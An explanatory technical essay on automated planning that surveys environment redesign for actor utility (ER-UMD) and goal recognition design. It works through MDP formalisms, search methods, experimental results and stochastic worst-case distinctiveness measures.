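# Goal recognisability versus utility in agents that alter their own environment

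## What does it mean to redesign an environment, and to recognise a goal?

Automated planning, a branch of computer science, studies how an agent can find actions that lead to its goal. Most planning research treats the agent's environment as fixed, but since the late 2000s some researchers have asked which changes to it would be worth making before the agent starts. Some look for changes that help the agent reach its goal more efficiently or reliably, while others look for changes that let an observer work out the goal sooner. An agent that can alter its own environment may have reason to pursue both aims, but a change that helps with one can hinder the other.

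*Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum in a living room and two possible changes to the room. Removing a chair may open a shortcut, and laying a high-friction tile on a slippery spot makes the robot less likely to slide somewhere unintended. We can add to this example a person in the doorway who sees the robot move and wants to know where it is heading, such as to the crumbs under the window or back to its charging dock. The robot is the actor, the person is the observer, and whoever removes the chair or lays the tile is the designer. Each allowed change is a modification. Unless stated otherwise, the designer makes all modifications before the actor takes its first step.

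### The room as a decision problem

Planners usually describe such a room as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states (where the robot stands, which patches are still dirty), a set of actions (move left, move right, clean) and a starting state. A transition function gives the probability f(s, a, s′) that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A reward function assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ, greater than 0 and at most 1, shrinks later rewards.

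Because actions can fail, a fixed list of moves is not enough. The robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state in which it might find itself. The expected utility of a policy is its total reward, averaged over all the ways in which the actions might turn out:

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the second, and so on. An optimal policy makes this average as large as possible.

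Much of the work on redesign uses a special case, the stochastic shortest-path problem. Every action has a cost until the actor reaches a goal state, and the actor looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. Suppose the robot needs six moves to reach the window, and each attempt at a move costs 1. One of the moves starts on a polished patch, where half of all attempts fail and leave the robot where it was. That move takes two attempts on average, so the expected cost of the trip is 5 + 2 = 7. A high-friction tile would raise the chance of success to four in five, which lowers the average for that move to 1.25 attempts and the expected cost of the trip to 6.25. If removing the chair opens a four-move route across dry floor, the trip costs 4. A designer who is allowed only one change and considers only the robot's costs should remove the chair.

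### What a designer can change

Keren, Pineda and colleagues formalise this choice as equi-reward utility maximizing design (ER-UMD). The designer has a finite list of modifications, a rule that determines the environment each one produces, and a constraint on which sequences of modifications are allowed. The constraint is often a design budget, which limits the number or total cost of modifications. The designer must find the allowed sequence that gives an optimal actor the highest expected utility. ER-UMD uses sequences because the order of modifications can matter. For example, a docking station can only be installed after a power outlet.

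A modification can change the starting state, the available actions or the outcome probabilities. Moving furniture changes the starting state, because different cells are occupied when the robot begins. Placing a spare tyre along the road does the same in a driving problem that Keren and colleagues borrow from a planning competition. Linking two unconnected places gives the actor a new action. The high-friction tile changes only how likely a move is to succeed. None of these modifications changes the reward function, so the robot still has the same job to do.

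More freedom of movement is not always an improvement. Removing the chair may also open the way to a corner where the robot can get stuck, as the 2017 paper points out. A robot with an optimal policy would avoid that corner if its moves never failed. On a slippery floor, it can slide in by accident, so the room may be better with the chair left in place. Whether a modification helps therefore depends on the whole transition function, not just the length of the shortest route.

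### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Goal Recognition Design*, a survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas (2020), describes a goal recognition problem in terms of its environment, its actor and its observer. The observer starts with a list of candidate goals. Each goal has a set of legal plans, which are the plans an actor with that goal might follow, given what the observer assumes about actors. The observer usually assumes that actors are optimal, so the legal plans are the lowest-cost ones or, where actions can fail, the policies with the lowest expected cost. In the simplest deterministic case, the observer rules out a goal once none of its legal plans begins with the steps seen so far, and has recognised the actor's goal when only one candidate is left.

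The survey illustrates this with an airport hall. Passengers enter on one side and head for either the domestic or the international gates, which lie to the left and right on the far side. They can move only straight ahead or sideways, so every route without a detour has the same length. A passenger can walk four steps straight across the hall before a turn reveals the destination. If the airport puts a fountain just inside the entrance, passengers have to turn at once, so their first step reveals the goal, but nobody's shortest route gets longer. Goal recognition design (GRD) is the search for changes of this kind. Its best-known measure, worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), is the greatest distance an actor can cover before its goal is clear. The fountain reduces wcd from 4 to 0.

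Recognition and design are different tasks, although design serves recognition. An observer who recognises a goal interprets one particular sequence of steps, whereas a designer has to consider every sequence that any legal actor might produce, before any actor has moved.

Goal recognition depends mostly on what the observer assumes about how actors behave. If an actor might wander anywhere, every step is compatible with every goal, and an observer who works only by ruling goals out can never rule out any. Even a small tolerance for detours makes goals harder to recognise. In the airport hall, a passenger for the domestic gates who accepts four extra steps can walk to the international gates before turning round. The fountain does not prevent this, and Keren and colleagues note that the airport would need a longer barrier. The assumption that actors take optimal routes is also doubtful for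 people, who often don't. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) replaces it with more general models of behaviour and reports experiments in which the redesigned environments made human goals easier to recognise.

The list of candidate goals is also an assumption. If the robot is heading for a spot that is not on the list, crossing off goals will leave none or, worse, a single wrong one.

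Some recognisers assign each goal a probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of goal g after observations o is proportional to P(o | g) × P(g), where P(o | g) is the probability that an actor with goal g would take the observed steps, and P(g) is the probability of g before any observations. A step that is inefficient for a goal then makes that goal less probable without ruling it out. This is useful when the floor is slippery, because a move towards the window may be an accident.

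### Recognisable, legible, explicable and private behaviour

Goal recognisability is how early and how surely an observer can infer an actor's goal. It can be high without any effort from the actor. The passengers who turn left or right at the fountain are taking their shortest routes and may not know that anyone is watching, but the layout of the hall makes their goals easy to recognise.

Legible behaviour is behaviour the actor chooses in order to help the observer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on robots that plan with human observers in mind, scores a plan's legibility by how little ambiguity it leaves among the possibilities the observer is considering. In the original hall, with no fountain, a passenger who turned left on the first step would be behaving legibly. The early turn adds no distance there, but in other layouts an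 actor may have to take a longer route to make its goal plain.

Explicable behaviour matches what the observer expects. Sreedharan and colleagues measure it by the distance between the robot's plan and the nearest plan the observer would have expected. A plan can be inexplicable even when the observer knows the goal. In their illustration, the robot makes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall, and an observer who knows the goal but not about the arm finds the detour odd. Behaviour can also be explicable without revealing the goal. In the airport example, a passenger who walks straight ahead does what an observer would expect of either kind of traveller, so the observer cannot tell which kind the passenger is.

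Private or obfuscating behaviour keeps the goal unclear for as long as possible. The calculations behind GRD are useful here too, because they find the longest route that does not reveal the goal, which a designer tries to shorten and a secretive actor would like to follow. In the tutorial *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren and Yeoh (2019) therefore ask whether each actor is unaware of being watched, tries to deceive the observer, or means to communicate its goal. In the same room, the goal of an unaware actor can be easy to recognise and that of a deceptive actor much harder.

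### Who chooses the modifications

The designer may be the observer, the actor or a third party, and the best redesign can depend on which of them it is, even if the room, the budget and the available modifications stay the same.

An observer who redesigns an environment to find out an actor's goal does not yet know that goal, so one layout has to work for every candidate. This is why work on GRD so often focuses on the worst case. The airport managers with their fountain are in this position. Ang, Chan and colleagues (2017) study a harder version, in which a defender monitors an environment where an adversary means to damage some target. The adversary chooses its route with the defender in mind, which makes the problem a game.

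An actor that redesigns its own environment knows its goal and can fit the room to it. A robot heading for the window does not need a clear path to the dock. If the robot considers only its own expected utility, any effect on recognisability is a by-product. The observer may also learn from the modification itself, because pushing a chair out of one path is evidence about where the robot means to go.

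Third parties can have many aims, but Keren, Pineda and colleagues study an altruistic designer, one with the same reward function as the actor, such as a householder who rearranges the furniture to help a robot. Their results carry over to a robot that redesigns its own room, because the best place for a chair does not depend on who moves it if both have the same reward, information and options. The transfer is limited, though, because redesign in ER-UMD happens offline, draws on a separate budget and uses little or none of the actor's own resources. A robot that has to push the chair itself uses time and battery, possibly in full view of the person in the doorway.

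Other third parties want something from the actor. A website operator rearranges pages so that visitors contribute more, whether or not the visitors would have chosen this. The designer's aim also does not have to concern utility or recognition. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) makes this point and offers a method that works with any measure the interested party supplies. The method assumes that the environment is fully observable and that actions never fail, so it does not cover the slippery living room.

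### Where the two problems come from

The website operator example comes from *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009). A year earlier, Zhang and Parkes had introduced environment design for a narrower problem, in which an interested party offers limited incentives so that an agent in an MDP will follow a desired policy. In the 2009 paper's general case, the agent has a fixed way of making decisions, the interested party can make limited changes to the agent's environment, and a goal function gives the value of the outcome to that party. Zhang and colleagues allow this function to depend on the agent's own preferences, since the designer might be altruistic, but they work only with functions of the agent's decision and the change. ER-UMD addresses the case where the function depends on the agent's preferences.

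Goal recognition design began separately, with *Goal recognition design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014). The paper introduced wcd, showed how to compute it with planning software, and reduced it by removing actions from the model, as a barrier does. A designer interested only in utility has no reason to remove actions. An optimal actor can ignore any action it doesn't want, so removing one can never raise its expected utility and may lower it. A recognition designer can limit the harm by requiring, for instance, that the cheapest route to every goal cost the same as before, a condition the airport fountain satisfies.

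*Redesigning stochastic environments for maximized utility*, a two-page paper by Keren, Gal and colleagues (2017), brings the two problems together in a model called Utility Maximizing Design, in which a designer modifies a stochastic environment to maximise the designer's own utility. The model becomes ER-UMD when the designer and the actor share the same utility, and GRD when their utilities are independent and the designer's measures how well an observer can recognise goals. The two cases are alike mostly in form. Both search through sequences of modifications, but the paper's heuristic for guiding that search, which is guaranteed not to miss the best redesign, is for the shared-reward case. Each case also gives the designer a single aim. Designing an environment where a robot can reach the window efficiently and an observer can tell early on that it is going there would require a utility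 function that weighs the effort of the trip against the delay before recognition, which neither case supplies.

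## How does an agent find the redesign that serves it best?

Leave the person in the doorway aside for now, and the question about the living room is which changes would lower the expected cost of the robot's trip the most. Keren and colleagues give this question a precise form in ER-UMD. A model has six parts:

- an initial environment ε⁰, with its states, actions, transition function and starting state
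- a reward function R, which assigns a number to every transition in every environment the designer could produce
- a discount factor γ
- a finite set Δ of single modifications
- a function F, which takes a modification and an environment and returns the modified environment
- a constraint Φ, which takes a sequence of modifications and an environment and returns 1 if the sequence is allowed there and 0 if it isn't

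F is deterministic, so a tile always ends up where the designer puts it, even if the robot can still slip on it. The model also assumes that the actor always knows its state and follows an optimal policy.

Write ε_σ for the environment that results from a sequence of modifications σ, and V*(ε_σ) for the expected utility of an optimal policy there, measured from the starting state. The ER-UMD problem is then:

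maximise V*(ε_σ) over all sequences σ with Φ(σ, ε⁰) = 1

In the living room, a designer with a budget of one modification uses it on the chair, which cuts the cost of the trip from 7 to 4. A budget of two allows the tile as well, but the trip still costs 4 because the new route doesn't cross the polished patch. Among equally good sequences, Keren and colleagues look for the one with the lowest design cost, so the designer should leave out the tile.

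### Helping an actor and helping oneself

The formula does not specify who chooses σ. If V^π(ε_σ) is the expected utility of a particular policy π in the modified environment, then:

max_σ V*(ε_σ) = max_σ max_π V^π(ε_σ) = max_(σ,π) V^π(ε_σ)

In the middle expression, a householder arranges the room and the robot then finds its best policy. In the expression on the right, the robot chooses the layout and the policy together. The two expressions are equal because taking the two maxima in turn gives the same value as taking both at once. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, start from the joint form. They define a solution as the pair of environment and policy with the highest expected return, and they allow either the agent or an outside supervisor to configure the environment.

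The step from the middle to the right fails when the designer's aim differs from the actor's, because the designer then has to predict which policy the actor will choose for its own reasons. If several policies are equally good for the actor, the designer may still care a great deal which one the actor follows, as the airport managers do when passengers have many equally short routes across the hall. A designer with the actor's reward function can ignore such ties.

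The equivalence also requires that the designer and the actor know the same things. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) models a designer who knows the user's goal and wants to help, but who also knows facts about how the environment works that the user must infer from the finished artefact. The best design may then have to communicate those facts, which a designer working for itself would never need to do. A helper can also lack information. Metelli and colleagues point out that two agents with the same task may need different environments if they can follow different policies, and a householder may not know what the robot can do. *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* (2019) studies how to infer an agent's abilities by watching it, if necessary after changing the environment to make those abilities easier to detect.

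### Design as the first part of the plan

Because one maximisation covers both the layout and the policy, an agent can find both by solving a single planning problem. DesignComp sets up this problem by including modifications as extra actions in the actor's own MDP, all before the actor's first real move. Keren and colleagues adapted this translation from a method for explaining why a planning task has no solution.

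The translation adds three things to the description of a state. The first is a switch called *execution*, which is initially off. The second is a counter for the remaining budget. The third is a marker for each action that the original environment lacks but a modification could make available.

Design actions can occur only while the switch is off, and each one advances the counter. Each design action either changes the starting state, for example by moving a chair, or makes one of the missing actions available. The model contains a second, more reliable version of the move across the polished patch, and laying the tile makes it available. The old version stays in the model, but an optimal actor has no reason to use it.

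A start action then turns the switch on, after which the agent can take ordinary actions but no longer design actions. With a budget of one, the robot's planner can compare three kinds of plan: starting at once (cost 7), laying the tile and then starting (cost 6.25), or removing the chair and then starting (cost 4). Because design actions never fail, the optimal solution is a fixed list of modifications followed by a policy for the resulting room.

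Keren and colleagues state that this combined problem has the same value as the best modified environment, so an optimal solution to one gives an optimal solution to the other. The two values are exactly equal when γ = 1, as in ordinary shortest-path problems. When γ is smaller, the definition as printed would discount the actor's rewards once for each design action and once for the start action, so longer design sequences would reduce those rewards more. Applying no discount during the design phase removes this distortion.

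Design actions carry no penalty in the basic version, so a planner might add a useless tile. Keren and colleagues prevent this with a tiny penalty for each modification, set to 0.0001 in their experiments. If the penalty is c and the budget is B, the planner can lose at most c × B by leaving out modifications worth less than the penalty.

DesignComp's main advantage is that it works with any MDP solver. However, these solvers treat the design phase like any other part of the problem, even though it is much simpler than what follows because nothing in it is random and it ends before the robot moves.

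### Searching through possible rooms

The obvious alternative is to try every allowed sequence and solve the MDP each one produces. With 20 possible modifications, a budget of three and no repeats, there are 7,241 sequences, including the empty one. Even if the order doesn't matter, 1,351 sets remain.

Best First Design, the other method in the 2017 paper, tries to avoid most of this work. It searches a tree whose root is the original room and whose branches each add one modification. The algorithm keeps a queue of partial designs, which it may still modify, and finished rooms, in which the actor would start work. It finds a finished room's exact value by solving the room's MDP. For a partial design, it only estimates the best value that any room further along that branch could offer. The algorithm repeatedly takes the most promising entry from the queue. If the entry is a partial design,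 the algorithm adds the design's extensions and its finished version to the queue. If the entry is a finished room, the search ends.

The algorithm finds an optimal design if its estimates are admissible, meaning never too pessimistic. An admissible estimate is never below the best reward achievable from that point or, if utility is a cost, never above the lowest achievable cost. Suppose the algorithm removes a finished room with an expected cost of 4 from the queue. Every other entry has an estimated cost of at least 4, and its true cost can only be the same or higher, so no other design can have a lower expected cost.

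To get admissible estimates, Keren and colleagues apply the modifications to an easier version of the environment and solve that instead. They call this the simplified-environment heuristic. One way to simplify is to turn each possible outcome of an action into a separate action with a certain result, and let the actor choose. The robot can then choose to cross the polished patch successfully every time. An actor in this easier room can do at least as well as in the real one, so the estimate is never too pessimistic. (The guarantee does not extend to goal recognition design, because simplification can change which policies are optimal and so lead the search to undervalue a modification.)

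In the living room, the estimated costs are 4 for removing the chair and 6 for laying the tile, and the exact cost of leaving the room alone is 7. The algorithm evaluates removing the chair first, gets an exact cost of 4 and stops. It solves two real MDPs and does not need to solve the one with the tile.

### What the estimate leaves out

The same estimates are much less useful if the chair has to stay. Suppose the designer can lay one tile on any of ten cells, nine of which are already dry. Only a tile on the polished patch helps, and it lowers the cost from 7 to 6.25. The robot never slips in the simplified room, so the estimated cost is 6 wherever the tile goes. That is below 6.25, the true cost of the best option, so the algorithm cannot stop until it has solved the real MDPs for all ten options and the unmodified room, which is no better than trying every option.

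The algorithm still finds the right cell because its estimates err only on the optimistic side. Ignoring slips therefore adds computation, most of all for modifications whose only purpose is to make accidents less likely, which would have no use in a deterministic environment.

Keren and colleagues use the tile to explain a result from their experiments, in which they simplified environments differently, by dropping the negative effects of actions. In a domain where blocks may explode, this simplification removes the explosions and therefore the benefit of the proposed modifications. With a budget of one, Best First Design took about six times as long as DesignComp in this domain, even when each used its best settings. Keren and colleagues suggest combining several estimates, so that a benefit missing from one can be included in another.

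### What redesign achieved in the 2017 experiments

The experiments used five domains from international planning competitions and a vacuum-robot domain that the authors built. Each domain had ten small instances. Each run had a budget of one, two or three modifications and a 30-minute limit. The table gives the average reduction in expected cost, with the number of instances solved in brackets.

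| Domain | Modifications available | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box World | relocate a truck; make wrong destinations less likely | 28% (8) | 42% (8) | 44% (7) |
| Blocks World | make dropped blocks less likely | 21% (6) | 24% (3) | 24% (3) |
| Exploding Blocks World | make dropped blocks less likely | 42% (10) | 42% (9) | 42% (9) |
| Triangle Tire | add spare tyres; make flat tyres less likely | 44% (9) | 51% (8) | 54% (6) |
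| Elevators | add a lift shaft; make falls less likely | 22% (9) | 24% (7) | 18% (1) |
| Vacuum robot | move or remove furniture; lay high-friction tiles | 15% (8) | 17% (6) | none solved |

The reductions range from 15 to 54 per cent, so a few well-chosen changes made a large difference in these domains. But the averages cover only the instances that the programs solved, and larger budgets left more of them unsolved. In Elevators, the figure of 18 per cent for a budget of three comes from the single instance that was still solved. It is lower than the figure for a budget of two, but a third modification cannot make matters worse, since the designer can always stop at two. The percentages also depend on which modifications were on the list, and none of these carried a penalty for the actor.

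With good settings, both new methods generally beat exhaustive search, though neither was best in every case. In Box World with a budget of one, the fastest version of Best First Design took less than half as long as exhaustive search.

Keren and colleagues also tried an approximate planner, which accounts for chance only a limited number of times and then treats the rest of the problem as deterministic. They left out Box World, which the planner couldn't handle, and allowed 20 minutes to solve each problem 50 times. In Exploding Blocks World, redesign raised the probability of reaching the goal by 0.41 to 0.50 but did not reduce the average cost. In Triangle Tire, the cost fell by 33 per cent with a budget of three, but the planner completed only three of the ten problems.

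The result that is hardest to call an improvement came from Elevators with a budget of one, where the average cost fell by 25 per cent but the probability of reaching the goal also fell, by 0.33. An optimal actor could have ignored whatever the modification added and done at least as well as before, but an approximate planner might do worse. The 2017 guarantees apply to actors that plan optimally, which real robots in large rooms often can't do.

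### Simplifying the modification instead

Two years later, in *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign*, Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2019) tried simplifying the modifications rather than the environment. They estimate a modification's value by replacing it with another that is at least as good. For example, if a tile reduces the chance of slipping from 50 to 10 per cent, they calculate the value of an imaginary tile that reduces it to zero. This deals with the problem of the ten cells. An imaginary perfect tile on the polished patch reduces the cost to 6, while one on a dry cell leaves it at 7, so the search tries the polished patch first and can then stop.

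The program also groups modifications. To estimate the benefit of removing one piece of furniture, it calculates the benefit of clearing the whole zone around it, stores the result and reuses it for every other piece in the zone. Large parts of a room may have no bearing on the robot's task, and the program can dismiss each with a single calculation.

Grouping is safe only if no modification reduces the actor's utility and the order of modifications doesn't matter. Modifications that only make new actions available meet both conditions, and Keren and colleagues note that all the modifications in the 2017 experiments were of this kind. But removing the chair that keeps a sliding robot out of a corner changes where the robot's existing moves may end, so clearing the whole zone could be worse than removing one harmless stool. The robot in the 2017 experiments never faced this danger, because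 a failed move left it where it was.

In the vacuum domain with a budget of three, exhaustive search took an average of 230 seconds on the instances that every method solved. The 2017 heuristic took 29 seconds, and the version that grouped modifications and stored the results took 6. Perfect tiles and similar replacements gave no speed-up alone, so the gain came from reusing stored values. In Blocks World with a budget of four, DesignComp examined almost 800,000 design nodes on average, while the fastest of the new methods examined about 1,900. DesignComp was sometimes faster for small budgets. No method solved any Box World instance with a budget of three or more within the 20-minute limit.

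### When the actor makes the change on the way

All these methods assume offline redesign, which suits a building whose owner prepares it for robots. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives the example of Amazon, which improved its warehouse robots' performance by rearranging the layout, covering skylights to reduce glare and repositioning air-conditioning units. The assumption suits a lone robot less well, because the robot has to push the chair aside itself.

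Standard MDPs can handle this case without a separate theory of design. The state must include the chair's position as well as the robot's, and pushing the chair becomes an ordinary action with a cost and a chance of failure. Suppose the chair is next to the robot's starting point and a push costs 2. If pushing always works, the trip costs 2 + 4 = 6, which is better than 7. If half of all pushes fail, the robot needs two attempts on average, so the trip costs 4 + 4 = 8 and the robot should leave the chair where it is. The expected cost already includes the effort of pushing, so no design budget is needed.

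A robot that can change its environment as it goes can wait to see whether a change is needed. For example, it may need to move a certain chair only if it slides into the wrong half of the room, and its policy can include that condition. An offline designer has to decide in advance, based on averages.

The drawback is that the state space can become very large. Ten modifications, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible layouts, and the planner may need a copy of every robot position for each layout. DesignComp already stores the layout as part of the state, so one could in principle turn it into an online model by allowing design actions after the start action and charging the actor for them. Keren and colleagues named online design as future work in 2017.

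Metelli and colleagues considered making configuration one of the agent's actions, but their model instead configures the environment once, at the beginning of each episode. They argue that a learning agent with configuration actions could no longer separate the effects of its policy from those of the environment, and that limits on the possible environments would be harder to impose. These are good reasons when a supervisor sets up the environment or when there are strict limits on what may change. They are weaker for a robot that has a known model of the room and only needs to determine whether pushing the chair is worth the effort.

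### Learning a policy and an environment together

Metelli and colleagues' own method deals with settings that can vary continuously, such as the stability of a car. A configurable MDP has a set of possible transition functions 𝒫 and a set of possible policies Π, and the algorithm improves its choice from both at once. At each step it picks a target policy π̄ and a target transition function P̄, then moves part of the way towards them:

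π′ = απ̄ + (1 − α)π  and  P′ = βP̄ + (1 − β)P

where α and β lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm chooses them by means of a lower bound on the improvement in expected return. The bound consists of the estimated gain from the change minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. As long as the bound is positive, the new pair is certain to be better than the old one. This caution suits machinery that bad experiments could damage, but the method can get stuck at a pair that no small step improves, even though a better pair exists elsewhere. Best First Design, with admissible estimates, can't get stuck in this way.

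One of the tests was a simulated racetrack where the driver could adjust the car's stability and, on one track, its engine boost. On the simpler track, the best stability setting was a mixture of the extremes, which a designer restricted to a short list of modifications might not have offered. Adjusting the car also helped little while the driving was still poor. Both tests were simple simulations, and the algorithm was given all the available transition functions in advance, so it learned which environment to choose without having to discover what each one was like.

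Much other work on automated redesign has a different purpose. *EnvHarness* (2026) describes a designer agent that rewrites the starting state and transitions of a benchmark to improve another agent's training. The designer can take a series of steps in the environment before the other agent begins, as in DesignComp. However, it is instructed to treat a task that the agent always completes as just as useless as an impossible one, whereas for an ER-UMD designer, a task that the actor always completes efficiently would be ideal.

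In *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) survey changes to planning tasks both before and during execution. They describe methods that identify in advance which changes in the world would allow a better plan, then watch for them so that the agent can replan if one occurs. Such an agent can use a door that someone else opens. They leave open whether an agent should create such an opportunity itself, perhaps after its first plan has failed. They also say that the planning community has not studied changes to actions that make lower-cost plans possible. This claim is too broad if it includes planning under uncertainty, where work on ER-UMD has had that aim since 2017, but their formal definitions cover only tasks in which actions never fail.

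### An objective without an observer

None of the six parts of an ER-UMD model represents an observer, a list of candidate goals, or what anyone believes about the actor. Suppose the designer can remove either of two chairs, and each removal opens a four-move route to the window across dry floor. The first route turns away from the charging dock on the first move, while the second shares its first three moves with the shortest route to the dock. The person in the doorway would recognise the robot's goal after one move on the first route and after four on the second, but ER-UMD assigns both redesigns the same value. If the second route were shorter by even a hundredth of a move, ER-UMD would choose it.

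## How is recognisability measured when actions can fail?

A designer who cares which of two equally short routes reveals the goal sooner needs a measure of recognisability, and the usual choice is worst-case distinctiveness (wcd). Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, define it for environments where actions never fail. They call the beginning of a plan a path. For an observer who sees every step, a path is non-distinctive if it begins legal plans for at least two different goals. The wcd of an environment is the cost of its most expensive non-distinctive path:

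wcd = max cost(p), over all paths p that begin legal plans for two or more goals

If every step counts as 1, worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is the number of steps in the longest path that could begin a plan for more than one goal. When the robot's routes to the window and the dock share only their first three moves, wcd is 3 and the fourth move reveals the goal. The lowest possible wcd is 0, which means the first step always reveals the goal.

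Once a path has become distinctive, it stays distinctive however the actor continues, so an algorithm can follow the plans for two goals from the start and stop where they diverge. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace, 2021) describes how the original 2014 method does this with ordinary planning software. The method models two imaginary agents that start in the same place, head for different goals and earn a small reward for each step they take together. The reward is too small to justify a detour, so both agents keep to shortest routes but separate as late as those routes allow. With more than two goals, the method repeats the calculation for every pair and keeps the largest result. Pairs are enough here because any path shared by three goals is also shared by two of them.

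### Counting attempts instead of moves

Suppose the second of the three shared moves starts on the polished patch, where half of all attempts fail. The robot could fail any number of times before it crosses, so there is no limit to how long the observer might wait. Wayllace, Hou and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes*, point out that a true worst case can therefore be infinite, which would make it useless for comparing layouts, so they replace the length of the shared path with its expected cost. In the living room this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, because the second move takes two attempts on average.

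When failed moves can take the actor to different places, the shared part is no longer a single path, so Wayllace and colleagues define it as part of a policy. A policy prefix assigns actions to some of the states that the actor can reach and leaves the others open. It is non-distinctive if it agrees with an optimal policy for one goal and also with an optimal policy for another. The states where the prefix runs out are its boundary states. For a prefix π, the expected cost of getting from state s to a boundary state is:

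V_π(s) = Σ f(s, π(s), s′) × [C(s, π(s), s′) + V_π(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′

Here f is the transition function, C is the cost of the step, and V_π is 0 at a boundary state. The wcd is the largest value of V_π at the starting state over all non-distinctive prefixes.

The 2016 algorithm computes it by first solving one MDP for each goal and storing all the optimal policies. For each pair of goals, it then collects the actions that optimal policies for both share in the same state, and builds every prefix these actions allow. Finally, it calculates the expected cost of each prefix and returns the largest.

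The expected value leaves out how much the wait varies. A wcd of 4 could mean a wait of exactly four steps, or an even chance of one step or seven. Wayllace and colleagues named measures of variance as future work.

The expectation counts attempts, including failed ones, rather than choices. A high-friction tile on the polished patch therefore lowers wcd from 4 to 3.25, because it reduces the average number of attempts there from 2 to 1.25. The observer waits less, but the routes to the window and the dock still diverge at the same cell.

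In her 2021 thesis, Wayllace adds that the wait should be measured in the observer's costs, which may differ from the actor's. A steep ramp might use as much of the robot's battery as five flat cells but delay the observer by only one step. Expected utility and wcd can therefore be in different units for the same journey. Her experiments set both costs to 1.

### Removing actions under a budget

The 2016 model only lets the designer make actions unavailable in particular states. The designer can remove at most k of these state-action pairs, and the optimal expected cost of reaching each goal must stay the same. The model therefore excludes the tile and any other change that would lower this cost. Wayllace's thesis also allows better sensors for an observer who can't tell some states apart, but these don't lower the actor's cost either.

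Wayllace and colleagues illustrate this with a five-by-five grid. The actor starts in the middle of the bottom row, and one possible goal lies on a shortest route to another, so the actor can walk all four steps to the nearer goal before an observer can tell whether it means to go further. Blocking three moves makes the routes diverge after two steps, without lengthening the shortest route to any goal. When each attempted move succeeds nine times in ten, blocking those three moves reduces wcd from 4.4 to 2.2.

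The search for the best removals covers every combination of up to k pairs, but considers only actions that belong to an optimal policy for some goal. If a pair of goals has a wcd at least as large as the best result so far, any useful combination must remove an action that serves one of those goals, so the search can skip the many combinations that do not.

The 2016 experiments used four domains from earlier work on deterministic goal recognition design, with four instances each and a limit of two days per run. The table gives the number of instances in which the algorithm reduced wcd, out of those it solved.

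| Domain (2016) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Largest proportional reduction in wcd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4.4 to 3.3 |
| Grid with locks and keys | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 4.4 to 2.2 |
| Block words | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 4.4 to 2.2 |
| Logistics | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 6.7 to 3.3 |

Removing one or two actions could halve wcd, but often no permitted removal reduced it. In two of the navigation grids, each goal had only one optimal policy, so blocking any action on it would have made the trip longer. In block words, where the goals are words spelled with blocks, two goals may differ by a single letter, which makes them hard to distinguish early.

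These experiments show little about how chance affects recognition, because every action either worked, with probability 0.9, or left the actor where it was. Each step therefore takes an average of 1/0.9 (about 1.11) attempts, and every wcd in the results is a whole number of steps divided by 0.9. The drop from 4.4 to 2.2, for example, means four steps became two. A deterministic analysis of the same grids would have chosen the same removals.

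### Why pairs of goals are not enough

A year later, Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems*, showed that the 2016 definition can give a value that is too low. Their example has three goals, g₀, g₁ and g₂, and every action costs 1. The first action is the same for all three and takes the actor to state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. What happens next depends on where it lands:

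- From s₁, an actor that wants g₀ goes straight there, while one that wants g₁ or g₂ moves to s₂.
- From s₂, an actor that wants g₁ goes straight there, while one that wants g₀ or g₂ moves to s₃, where the routes to those two goals part.

The 2016 definition can understate wcd because it compares goals two at a time. In this example, an actor heading for g₂ always takes two steps before its goal is clear, so wcd should be 2. Its first step lands it at s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and its second step also suits g₁ from s₁ or g₀ from s₂. The definition calculates the expected number of shared steps for each pair of goals and takes the largest. Goals g₁ and g₂ share a second step only from s₁, which gives 1 + ½ = 1.5. Goals g₀ and g₂ share one only from s₂, which also gives 1.5, and g₀ and g₁ never share one. The definition therefore returns 1.5.

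In a deterministic environment, the longest ambiguous path is consistent with the same pair of goals throughout. Here, chance determines which other goal the observer might confuse with g₂, so no single pair explains the ambiguity in both outcomes.

Considering all the goals together adds a difficulty, because the goals that remain possible depend on how the actor reached its current state. An actor that reaches s₃ after landing at s₂ might want g₀ or g₂. One that reaches it through s₁ must want g₂, since it would otherwise have gone straight to g₀. An ordinary MDP doesn't record the route, so it represents both cases as the same state, s₃.

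Wayllace and colleagues solve this with an augmented MDP, in which each state is a pair (s, H), where s is the actor's state and H is the set of goals that are still possible. At the start, H contains every goal. If G(a) is the set of goals for which action a is optimal in state s, then taking action a leads to a state with the set H ∩ G(a). The augmented process has two versions of s₃, one with the set {g₀, g₂} and one with only g₂. Outcome probabilities and costs stay the same, and the process ends when any further action would leave fewer than two goals.

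The new measure, all-goals wcd, is the value W of the starting state in this equation:

W(s, H) = max Σ f(s, a, s′) × [C(s, a, s′) + W(s′, H ∩ G(a))]

The maximum runs over actions that leave at least two goals possible, and W is 0 if no such action exists. In the example, the first step adds 1 and either outcome allows one more ambiguous step, so W = 2.

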